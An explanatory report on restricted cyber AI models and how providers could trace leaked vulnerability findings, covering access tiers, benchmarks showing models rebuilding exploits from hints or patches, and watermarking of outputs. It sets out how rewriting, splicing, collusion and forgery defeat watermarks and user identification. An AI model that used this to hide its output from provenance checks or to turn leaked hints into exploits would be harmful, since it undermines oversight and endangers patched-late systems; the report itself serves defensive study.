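# Tracing Leaks from Restricted AI Models When Knowledge Leaks Instead of Text

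## Restricted cyber models and what can leak from them

A restricted cyber model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws and is available only to people and organisations its developer has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such models. They restrict access because the same skill is useful for attack and defence. A model that finds the weak point in a hospital's network for its security team would find it just as easily for an extortionist.

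The developer checks users before giving them access. A vetted user (a person or organisation that the developer has admitted) can then read the model's answers, forward them, rewrite them or discuss them with others. If an outsider learns of a flaw that the model found for one such user, the developer will want to identify the user from whom the leak came, which is called attribution. Attribution is far easier when the outsider has the model's own text than when the outsider has only learned the information in it.

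### Flaws, exploits and embargoes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. A proof of concept is minimal code or input that shows the vulnerability is real, such as a file that crashes the program, but it falls short of an exploit. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about.

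A vulnerability is usually under embargo between discovery and patch, meaning that the few people who know of it keep it from the public. The finder tells the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update on its first restricted programme, gives the industry convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention, but its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (Claude is its family of models), covers only flaws that Anthropic finds.

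Many vulnerabilities are currently under embargo. By that May update, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A few maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Members also found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Some people knew about each of these flaws while it was still secret.

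### Who gets in and what they receive

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

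On 6 October it folded Glasswing into a larger scheme, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced with three tiers of access. The rules have moved a little since then. In the version current at the start of December, Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
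| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual proves identity with a government document and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest to measures including background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and the old Glasswing members move into that tier. In an October version of the same help page, Anthropic wrote that it takes more care when admitting organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement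 customers, because they might pass capabilities on.

Members who move up a tier mostly get fewer refusals. Automatic filters block dangerous requests to the models, and the tier sets how much they block. Help Net Security reported a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. For a user outside the programme, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that complete working attacks, the material most worth stealing, will come mainly from accounts in the upper two tiers.

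OpenAI began with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, it was already planning for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos*. Applicants describe the work they want to do, and OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, according to its earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The programme is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI split it into two tiers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers the company's general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models it has trained for security work, as The Stack described in *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members*.

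The newest Red model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to some Daybreak Red customers, with the others to follow. By default, programs can query it only from OpenAI-approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Companies such as Mozilla and Cisco use the model. Public bodies also have access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists a NATO agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

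### What members may pass on

At first, Glasswing partners could share their findings with one another but not outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be free to tell smaller organisations with similar software what the model had found, since many of them would never get access or could not afford to use it. He accepted that someone should vet the recipients. The letter, which his office printed in full in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), made the same request of OpenAI.

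On 18 May 2026 Anthropic said it was loosening the terms. Partners may now share findings, tools and code from the programme, at their own discretion, with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. The one condition is that partners respect responsible-disclosure norms, Babu (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. In practice this means leaving time for a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker, as The Next Web noted in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

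Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change, but the dates make that doubtful. Quartz (2026) dated the letter to the Monday of the announcement, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Lawmakers and others had been making the same complaint, so it may well have influenced the decision even if this letter came late. Anthropic, quoted by Babu, said that partners had initially asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets, and that the programme had since matured. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security found it more believable that Anthropic was reacting to Daybreak, which OpenAI had just announced. In Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*, she also called "own discretion" a grey area because no law or convention sets out what that discretion should be based on.

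Her complaint also matters for tracing. If a partner may lawfully give a finding to a dozen other companies, the finding's appearance outside the programme no longer proves that anyone broke a rule.

When Anthropic merged its programmes in October, it let existing members keep the models they already used on their existing terms, so the May terms still apply to that use. For newer models and newer members, what the Cyber Verification Program allows depends on the purpose. Internal use covers an organisation's own systems, as well as independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure within rules that the help page does not spell out. Security work for customers needs separate approval for each service. Even with approval, the customer of a managed service receives only finished work that the member's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. The customer therefore gets the knowledge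 without the model's wording, and anything the customer leaks may contain little or none of the original text.

OpenAI's published conditions focus on how members use its models. Members must do only lawful, authorised work within the scope OpenAI approved, and must accept its Cyber Abuse Policy. Here too, findings are shared with others. CERT Polska, the Polish response team for computer security incidents, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers and reported them to the manufacturer, which released fixes.

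This sharing enlarges the recipient set, which here means everyone who was given a particular piece of knowledge before it leaked. In April 2026 the set was perhaps close to a list of accounts, but it now includes people who have never used the model. For example, Quartz reported that US banks with access to Mythos have passed findings to community and regional banks without it.

### One flaw, five leaks

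An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Tarnpack is an imaginary open-source library that unpacks compressed archives, and many products contain it. Ines, a security engineer at an equally imaginary power company with Red Team Access, asks a restricted model to examine it. The model reports that Tarnpack trusts a length stated in the header of each archive without checking it, so that a malformed archive can corrupt the program's memory. It adds a proof of concept and then a working exploit. Ines shows everything to two colleagues and sends the report to Tarnpack's two maintainers, who start on a patch. The recipient set is five people. Nine days later, with the embargo still running, an outsider knows about the flaw. What reached the outsider could be any of these:

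1. An exact copy of the output. Someone forwards the report and the exploit as they stand, down to the comments in the code.
2. An edited copy. Someone shortens the report and changes parts of the code, but much of the wording and structure survives.
3. A reimplemented exploit. A programmer who has understood the flaw writes new code for it without copying the old. It attacks the same weakness and need not share a line with what the model wrote.
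4. A written description. A few sentences, in the sender's own words, explain that Tarnpack trusts the length in the header and that a false one corrupts memory. There is no code.
5. A bare hint. "Have a look at how Tarnpack reads its headers."

The exact copy and the edited copy are artifact leaks, which pass on some or all of the model's own text or code. The reimplemented exploit, the description and the hint are knowledge leaks, which pass on only what someone learned from the output. Real cases will be harder to classify. Someone might paste ten lines of the proof of concept under a description, and an edited copy can be changed so much that it is hard to tell from a reimplementation.

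A hint is partial knowledge, such as which file contains a vulnerability or what kind of error it is. The outsider still has work to do, and researchers have begun to measure how much by having people and models rebuild exploits from incomplete information. *Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws a related distinction. A data hazard comes from specific, detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. The model's exploit for Tarnpack is clearly data. The hint is closer to an idea, though an unusual one, since it concerns one routine in one library and stops being useful once everyone has installed the patch.

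### Three questions in one word

A provider investigating the Tarnpack leak has three main aids. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text or code that the holder of a key can detect. A canary is a detail planted so that its reappearance shows which copy or recipient it came from. A log is the provider's record of accounts, prompts, outputs and times. Anthropic makes keeping this record a condition of membership, with some exemptions. These aids help answer different questions, but people use "attribution" for all of them.

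A watermark might establish whether an AI model wrote a leaked exploit, if the exploit was copied exactly, but knowing this narrows down the source less than it used to. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released to verified organisations on 9 November, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has comparable models, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within six to twelve months. Finding that a model didn't write the exploit doesn't clear anybody either, since a person may have written it by hand after reading the model's report.

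The log may not identify which account the Tarnpack finding came from. It will show that Ines's account received the finding, and on what day, but it may show the same for a second member who happened to scan the same library. There may also have been no leak. In independent rediscovery, someone outside the recipient set finds the same vulnerability on their own, and the provider would see the same evidence as if the finding had leaked.

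Tracing a leak to an account may not show who passed the information on, because accounts belong to organisations as often as to people, and outsiders may not know who uses them. When the Indian company Data Ingenious announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, The Tech Portal noted that the company had not disclosed its tier or which staff could use the model. Anthropic knows more than the press about who uses an account, and some of its security rules tie accounts more closely to people. From 15 December, for example, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use an account and that work for anyone who copies them. Such rules help if a thief used Ines's account, but not if the leak came from her two colleagues, who read the report on her screen, or from the maintainers, who may never have had an account with the provider.

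## How much must be passed on to rebuild an exploit

The five Tarnpack leaks leave the outsider with very different amounts of work. Someone who receives the exploit can run it. Someone who gets only the hint about headers still has to find the flaw, show that it is real and write the attack. If hardly anyone could do that, a provider could concentrate on copies of the model's text and mostly ignore hints. But if a few hundred dollars of computing is enough, a spoken hint is nearly as useful as the exploit file, and it carries no watermark.

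Most of the measurements use AI models as the recipients. Researchers give a model part of the information about a real flaw and count how often the model works out the rest. This is a reasonable stand-in for a leak because an outsider with a tip would now probably start by giving it to a model.

### Know-how that a tip did not carry

For a long time, most people who knew where a flaw was still could not exploit it. They lacked what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. Harry Collins gave the best-known example in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The laboratories had published descriptions, but Collins found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In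 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers similarly depended on judgement built up over years of designs and tests, so if the work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would be partly "uninvented" even if the documents survived.

Exploit writing was similar in many ways. A malformed file may crash a program at once, but getting from the crash to control of the machine takes a long series of choices that depend on the particular program and the defences around it. People learned to make those choices by trying. In an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe this as the part of an attack that used to be most limited by a shortage of expertise. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit, even though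 they had been publicly disclosed.

Few people could use a hint, so whoever built a working exploit probably belonged to a fairly small group of specialists. An investigator could ask which of them knew someone with access.

### From a hint to the flaw

The most revealing hint, short of a full explanation, is the faulty code itself. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested how far much smaller models could get with that code. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and he was arguing that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive its model's abilities were.

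Fort chose a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, which Anthropic had presented as one of the model's main finds. He cut out the one function containing the flaw, explained what the function did and which value an outsider controlled, and asked eight models to assess it for security problems. Each found the flaw in a single request. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage.

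Some of that success came from the way he asked. After a reader found that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort reran the test. Of the seven models he tried on the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, called it safe in all three runs. Three others called it vulnerable every time. A model that calls any suspicious code vulnerable would have passed the original test too. Fort also tried a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. One of the eight models reconstructed the whole problem, although Fort says his prompts often contained extra hints.

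A filename is a much smaller hint, closer to the sentence about Tarnpack's headers. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, telling them only which file or files to examine. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, for 54 in all. An attempt counted as a success only if the model correctly identified the flaw's location, cause, trigger and likely effect.

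Six attempts succeeded, four of the nine on the FreeBSD flaw and two on a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. No model found any of the remaining four flaws when assigned to it, though one model found one of them by accident while searching for another flaw. The models rarely finished without submitting a candidate, and most of the 53 they submitted were plausible faults elsewhere in the right file.

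On the same FreeBSD flaw, all eight models succeeded in Fort's experiment, while four of nine attempts succeeded in David and Gervais's. The amount of code explains part of the difference. Fort supplied one function, while David and Gervais supplied two files totalling 2,946 lines. Fort also told the models which value came from outside, which is close to half the answer when the flaw is a missing length check. The tasks differed too. Fort's models had to recognise a problem in code that was almost certain to contain one, while the models in the other experiment had to choose among many suspicious-looking places and got no credit for finding a real flaw in the wrong place.

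The overall figure of 6 successes in 54 attempts is a poor guide to what an outsider with a current model could do, because it combines results from older and newer models. David and Gervais label one model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. If the identifier is right, a third of the attempts used a model about a year old. Their version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, dates from July 2025. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, made five of the six successful attempts and found the FreeBSD flaw every time.

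Some models appear in more than one test, which helps to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the model. Later in April, Fort, in *System Over Model*, gave six models an entire FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines instead of an excerpt. This time a simple scanner prepared the ground. A model first wrote a briefing on the file, a further request looked for flaws with the help of examples of common errors, and several rounds of review threw out weak findings. The results for the models that Fort had already tested on the isolated function, and for Kimi K2, were as follows:

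| Model | One function, with context | Whole file, with AISLE's scanner | Whole files, David and Gervais |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Not tested |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Three of the four models did worse with the larger amount of code. But across all six models that Fort ran through the scanner, 13 of 18 runs found the flaw, and 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file correctly reported no such flaw. Careful preparation can evidently make up for much of what a smaller hint leaves out. Fort knew the answer beforehand and had tuned his prompts for memory errors in C, the type he was looking for, so the method is probably less effective than the figure suggests.

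The scanner examines every file separately, so it can also work without any hint. Fort ran it over the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, which has about 35,000 source files. After ten hours he had hundreds of findings. He reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs that nobody had reported. All of his experiments that weekend cost less than $100. A filename therefore mostly saves the outsider from sorting through hundreds of suspects, since a single file yields only a few. The same tools also make it easier for unconnected finders to report the same flaw.

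Six flaws are too few to show in which kinds of software a hint helps a model find flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran the file-level test on 95 flaws in eight open-source projects. It gave ten small or cheap models the relevant files, with a median of 911 lines, and let each model make four passes. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws. On average, a single pass found about two thirds of the flaws that the same model found in four, so an outsider who fails once has good reason to try again.

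Mixing models helped too. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, or about 70 cents for each of the 95 searches. Four passes with only GPT-5.6 luna cost $128 and found 65.

The programming language made a large difference. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 63% of those in PHP, another language common on the web, but only 31% of those in C. The gap remained when Simecek and colleagues compared flaws of the same broad type. They suspect the reason is that a single file of web code usually shows where untrusted data comes in, while in C the evidence is often spread over many functions. Tarnpack's flaw is memory corruption, so it would most likely be a C library. On these figures, a small model that knows only the filename would miss the flaw more often than it would find it.

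Everyone who wrote *HoF-Bench* worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and they built the benchmark from flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered. This excludes any flaw too hard for such a system to find, which probably raises the scores. The flaws were also public by the time of the test, so the models may have seen some of them in training. No frontier model took part in the search, which would push the scores in the other direction.

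### From the flaw to a working exploit

Exploiting a flaw takes much more than recognising it. Fort described FreeBSD's defences to his models and asked how they would attack the flaw. Many of the plans looked sensible, but he did not run any of them. None matched the method that Mythos Preview had used to get around a limit on the size of the attack, though several models proposed alternatives.

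CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, provides a better measure of how much a written description helps. It has four levels, each giving the model more information. The first provides only the source code, the second adds a short description of the flaw, the third adds a record of the crash, and the fourth adds the patch. At every level, the model has to produce a proof of concept, not a full exploit.

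Developers normally report results for the level that includes a description of the flaw, similar to the few sentences about Tarnpack's false lengths. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for its GLM-5.3, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are a developer's own figures, they cover flaws that were already public, and they don't show how much worse the models would do with the source code alone. Even so, a good description now seems to be usually enough for a model to write a proof of concept. Microsoft now sends some of its security partners written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code, which withholds much less if a model can write the code from the description.

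GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Z.ai held back the download for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the model is out, an outsider can use it to work on a tip without an Anthropic or OpenAI account, and neither company will have a record of the work.

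Full exploits are harder. ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit when it already has the vulnerability, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Z.ai's figures are 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. Anthropic ran the benchmark itself and got much lower numbers. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and the older Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The two companies must have run or scored the benchmark differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. In Anthropic's test, at least, the freely available GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept for selected partners.

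A patch, a different sort of hint, shows exactly which lines the maintainers changed but may not explain why. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. They gave each model the code change, the component's name, a severity rating, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the fixed one.

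Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18. The first took about 12 minutes, and it had 13 within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of them into exploits in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a generally available model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, produced 11 proofs of concept and two exploits.

They also tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish that source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs, using Microsoft's short public notices as a guide. Mythos Preview produced 18 proofs of concept for about $2,200. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built such an exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for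 13 of those.

The Firefox test covered only one component, without the full browser's other layers of defence. In October the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, could attack the complete browser. It gave the model the version number of a Firefox release and access to the code changes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published since. The model had to identify the security fixes itself and build an attack that would read a file from the user's computer when the user opened a web page.

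Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases tested, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The published fixes revealed only part of what the attack needed. To escape the closed-off process in which Firefox handles web pages, the model needed one more flaw, which nobody had made public, and it found that flaw without a hint in every case. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

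A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. This is evidence that not every patch can now be turned into an exploit cheaply, although a stronger model might succeed.

These results limit what an exploit can prove about a leak. Xiao and colleagues found that the Firefox fixes they studied had been public for a median of 19 days before reaching users in a release. During that patch gap, an outsider can work from the fix without a tip. Suppose Tarnpack's maintainers add their patch to the library's public code a week after Ines reports the flaw. If an exploit appears two days later, the patch explains it as well as a leak does. An exploit known to predate the patch is much better evidence that knowledge leaked.

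### Who can use a tip now

Low prices do not show that little skill is needed. The laboratories that Collins studied could afford parts but lacked contact with people who knew how to make the laser work. Xiao and colleagues claim that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". A later Anthropic test at least recorded how much human attention was used. As Kumari reports, Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the Chinese model, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome, along with a second known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit for one type of computer. This took eight hours of model work, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

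Those 20 minutes came from Anthropic's own researchers, though, who know what to ask for and can tell when a model is on the wrong track. A beginner might need far longer or never succeed. Anthropic also published the results as a warning about open-weight models, which compete with its own.

Specialists had also prepared the test environment. For the Windows experiment, Xiao and colleagues set up a machine that crashed as soon as a memory error occurred, and wrote scripts that compiled the model's code, ran it there and reported the result. An outsider with a tip would have to build something similar or find it elsewhere. Unlike the laser builders' know-how, this kind can be turned into software, which is easy to copy. Fort published AISLE's scanner as a single file of about 1,700 lines, which people can run even if they could never have written it.

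Judgement about which findings to trust has proved harder to pass on. In David and Gervais's experiment, a second round of checks by the same models accepted many of the wrong candidates, and Fort needed human review to get from hundreds of findings to a few real bugs. A small tip helps most at this stage. An outsider whose scanner has listed twenty suspicious places in Tarnpack may not know where to start, and one sentence about headers could reduce the list to two or three. That sentence would have meant little to the same person a few years ago, so an investigator can no longer assume that a specialist wrote an exploit, or that a leak detailed enough to matter must have left a document behind.

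If models had made exploit writing easy for many more people, attacks would probably follow disclosure faster than before. So far, public records do not show this. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 records of disclosed flaws, along with data on when attackers began to use them, in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research that has not yet been peer reviewed. The number of disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools, or exploit writing may not have been what held most of them back. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers must still find targets and deliver the attack. The records also contain only attacks that somebody noticed, so if an outsider quietly used the tip about Tarnpack during the embargo, the attack might never appear in them.

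## Watermarks and planted strings in text and code

If the outsider who knows about Tarnpack has a document or code file, the provider can test it for marks. Some marks show only that a particular model wrote the text, while others identify the account that received it. All of them are in the wording or code itself, so the test depends on how much of it reached the outsider. For the best-known kind of watermark, a short formula gives the amount needed.

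### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. In ordinary prose several tokens would often do equally well, so a provider can influence the draw without spoiling the text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way of doing this that much later work builds on. It repeats four steps for every token:

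1. A program computes a number from the previous token and a secret key, and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token and key always produce the same division.
3. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
4. The model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

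Green tokens therefore come up more often than they otherwise would, except where only one token fits. After "Barack", for example, the model will write "Obama" whether or not that token is green.

To test a text, the key holder rebuilds the lists, which does not require the model, counts the green tokens and calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In unmarked text, about γT tokens should be green by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of the chance variation around γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as marked when z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

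Suppose the report that Ines received is 400 tokens long and γ is 0.5. Chance alone would make about 200 tokens green, with a standard deviation of 10. If 300 are green, z is 10, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If someone rewrites the report so that only a tenth of it keeps the pattern, those 40 tokens include about 30 green ones, and the other 360 include about 180, as unmarked text would. The expected total is 210 and the expected z is 1. Roughly one unmarked text in six scores at least that high. If a programmer reads the report closely and then writes a new exploit of 400 tokens, the expected count is 200 and the expected z is 0.

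A watermark can remain detectable after some rewriting if the text is long enough. At the rate in this example, an untouched text needs 64 tokens for an expected z of 4. If half the text keeps the pattern, it needs 256, and if a tenth does, 6,400. A long report may therefore still be traceable after a fairly thorough rewrite, while a short one will not. A bare hint is too short to trace even when someone copies it word for word. With γ at 0.5, z can never exceed the square root of T, so a dozen tokens about Tarnpack's headers cannot score above 3.5 even if all of them are green.

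Detection also depends on where the surviving words are. A leaker who pastes one paragraph of the model's report into a long email leaves a dense patch of green in unmarked text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that searches for such patches and corrects for the number of places it looks. They put a block of 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document stopped working at about 4,000 tokens, but the search still found the block in a 12,000-token document, with odds of less than 1 in 10,000 that chance explained it. Detection got much worse when they scattered the 400 tokens in five pieces over 8,000 tokens.

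In many newer watermarks, including the one in *TextSeal*, the provider replaces the model's random draw with numbers that look random but come from the key and the last few tokens. These watermarks do not favour a list of tokens, and averaged over all keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. Google uses a watermark of this type, SynthID, in its Gemini models. Readers do not seem to notice such marks. Sander and colleagues had three annotators compare each of 6,000 pairs of answers, one marked and one not. The result was a tie for 79% of the pairs, and the rest split almost evenly. The test uses a different formula from the green-list test but the same logic, because words that someone else chose match the key's numbers only by chance.

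### Naming a user

A pattern that is the same in everyone's output shows only which model wrote a text. To find out who received the text, the provider has to vary the pattern by user, for example by giving each user a separate key. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that a tester would then have to try every key, which is too slow for a service like ChatGPT with well over 100 million users. Trying every key is practical for a restricted model with a few thousand users.

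The other method encodes the user's number in the text as bits. Telling n users apart takes log₂ n bits, rounded up to a whole number. That is six bits for 50 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing at its launch, and thirteen for 5,000 people. In the construction by Cohen and colleagues, each bit has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The model writes using one key from each pair, and the tester checks which key's pattern appears in the text. Because all the bits share the same text, identifying a user takes a longer excerpt than showing that the model wrote the text.

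Published methods can in theory carry more than enough data to identify a user. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) lists user IDs and timestamps as typical contents of a watermark and tests messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. Recovering the messages reliably is harder. *Look It Up* (2026) compares three earlier methods on texts carrying 24-bit messages. The weakest recovered the whole message from 30.4% of the texts, and the others from 90.0% and 96.0%. With 16-bit messages, the weakest method's recovery rate rose to about 74% for short texts.

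A misread bit can do more harm than an unreadable mark because it can identify the wrong user. Thirteen bits allow 8,192 numbers, so with 5,000 users most wrong numbers would belong to somebody. Using many more bits than the minimum reduces this risk, because nearly all errors then produce a number that the provider never assigned. Some decoders will also extract a number from unmarked text, as *XMark* (2026) notes, unless the designer adds a test for whether a mark is present.

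Separate keys have a similar weakness, because every extra key adds another chance of a false match. If the threshold stays at 4 and the provider tries 50 keys on an unmarked text, the chance that at least one matches is under 0.2%. With 5,000 keys, it is about one in seven. Raising the threshold to about 5.7 brings the risk for 5,000 keys back to what it was for a single key. The untouched report in the example, with a z of 10, would still exceed that threshold, but a heavily edited one might not.

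Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, measured this effect. Their standard method wrongly flagged 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 user IDs and 29.5% with 2,000. The rates are high partly because they chose thresholds for overall accuracy, which counts a missed text as much as a false alarm. A provider should not use thresholds chosen this way to accuse a customer. Fu and Russell also tested a version that reserves some tokens for signaling only that the text is marked, and its false alarms did not rise with the number of users. If other evidence has already narrowed the suspects to three accounts, an investigator can more simply test only those three keys.

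Several users may also work together. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film distributor who sends each reviewer a slightly different copy. If one reviewer leaks a copy, the differences show whose it was, but if several reviewers splice scenes from their copies, the result matches none of them exactly. Mathematicians have designed fingerprinting codes for this situation, which assign the versions so that any spliced copy can be traced to at least one of the people involved and, except with very small probability, to nobody else. These codes work only up to a number of colluders that the distributor fixes in advance. They cannot guarantee that more than one colluder is caught, because the others may have contributed nothing to the leaked copy.

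Protecting against collusion takes a lot of text. In the scheme by Cohen and colleagues, the amount needed grows a little faster than the square of the number of colluders, so guarding against four colluders takes more than four times as much text as guarding against two. A vulnerability report of a page or two may not be long enough. The code also doesn't help if two members only compare what they learned, because they splice no text.

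Even a correctly decoded watermark identifies only an account, not the person who passed the text on. Someone might also forge a watermark. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) reports that an attacker without the key can make some decoders return the ID of a user who had nothing to do with the text, so a provider should not treat a decoded ID as conclusive.

A provider may not need a watermark to trace an exact copy. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) treats a complete ledger of every prompt and response as the ideal, since a provider could look up a leaked passage in it. A watermark is a substitute for that ledger when keeping or searching one is impractical.

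### Why code has less room for a mark

A watermark needs places where the model could have written something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a one-line loop that adds up a list of numbers. After the first few characters, the rest is nearly fixed, so a person and a model would write much the same line. Such text has low entropy, meaning there is little uncertainty about what comes next.

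The formula shows how much this weakens detection. Suppose the model has a real choice for only a fifth of the tokens in a piece of code, and those tokens are green as often as in the earlier example. A file of 400 tokens would then have about 220 green ones, which gives a z of 2. Reaching an expected z of 4 would take 1,600 tokens of such code, compared with 64 tokens of prose. An exploit probably leaves the model even less choice than most code does, since many of its values have to be exactly right.

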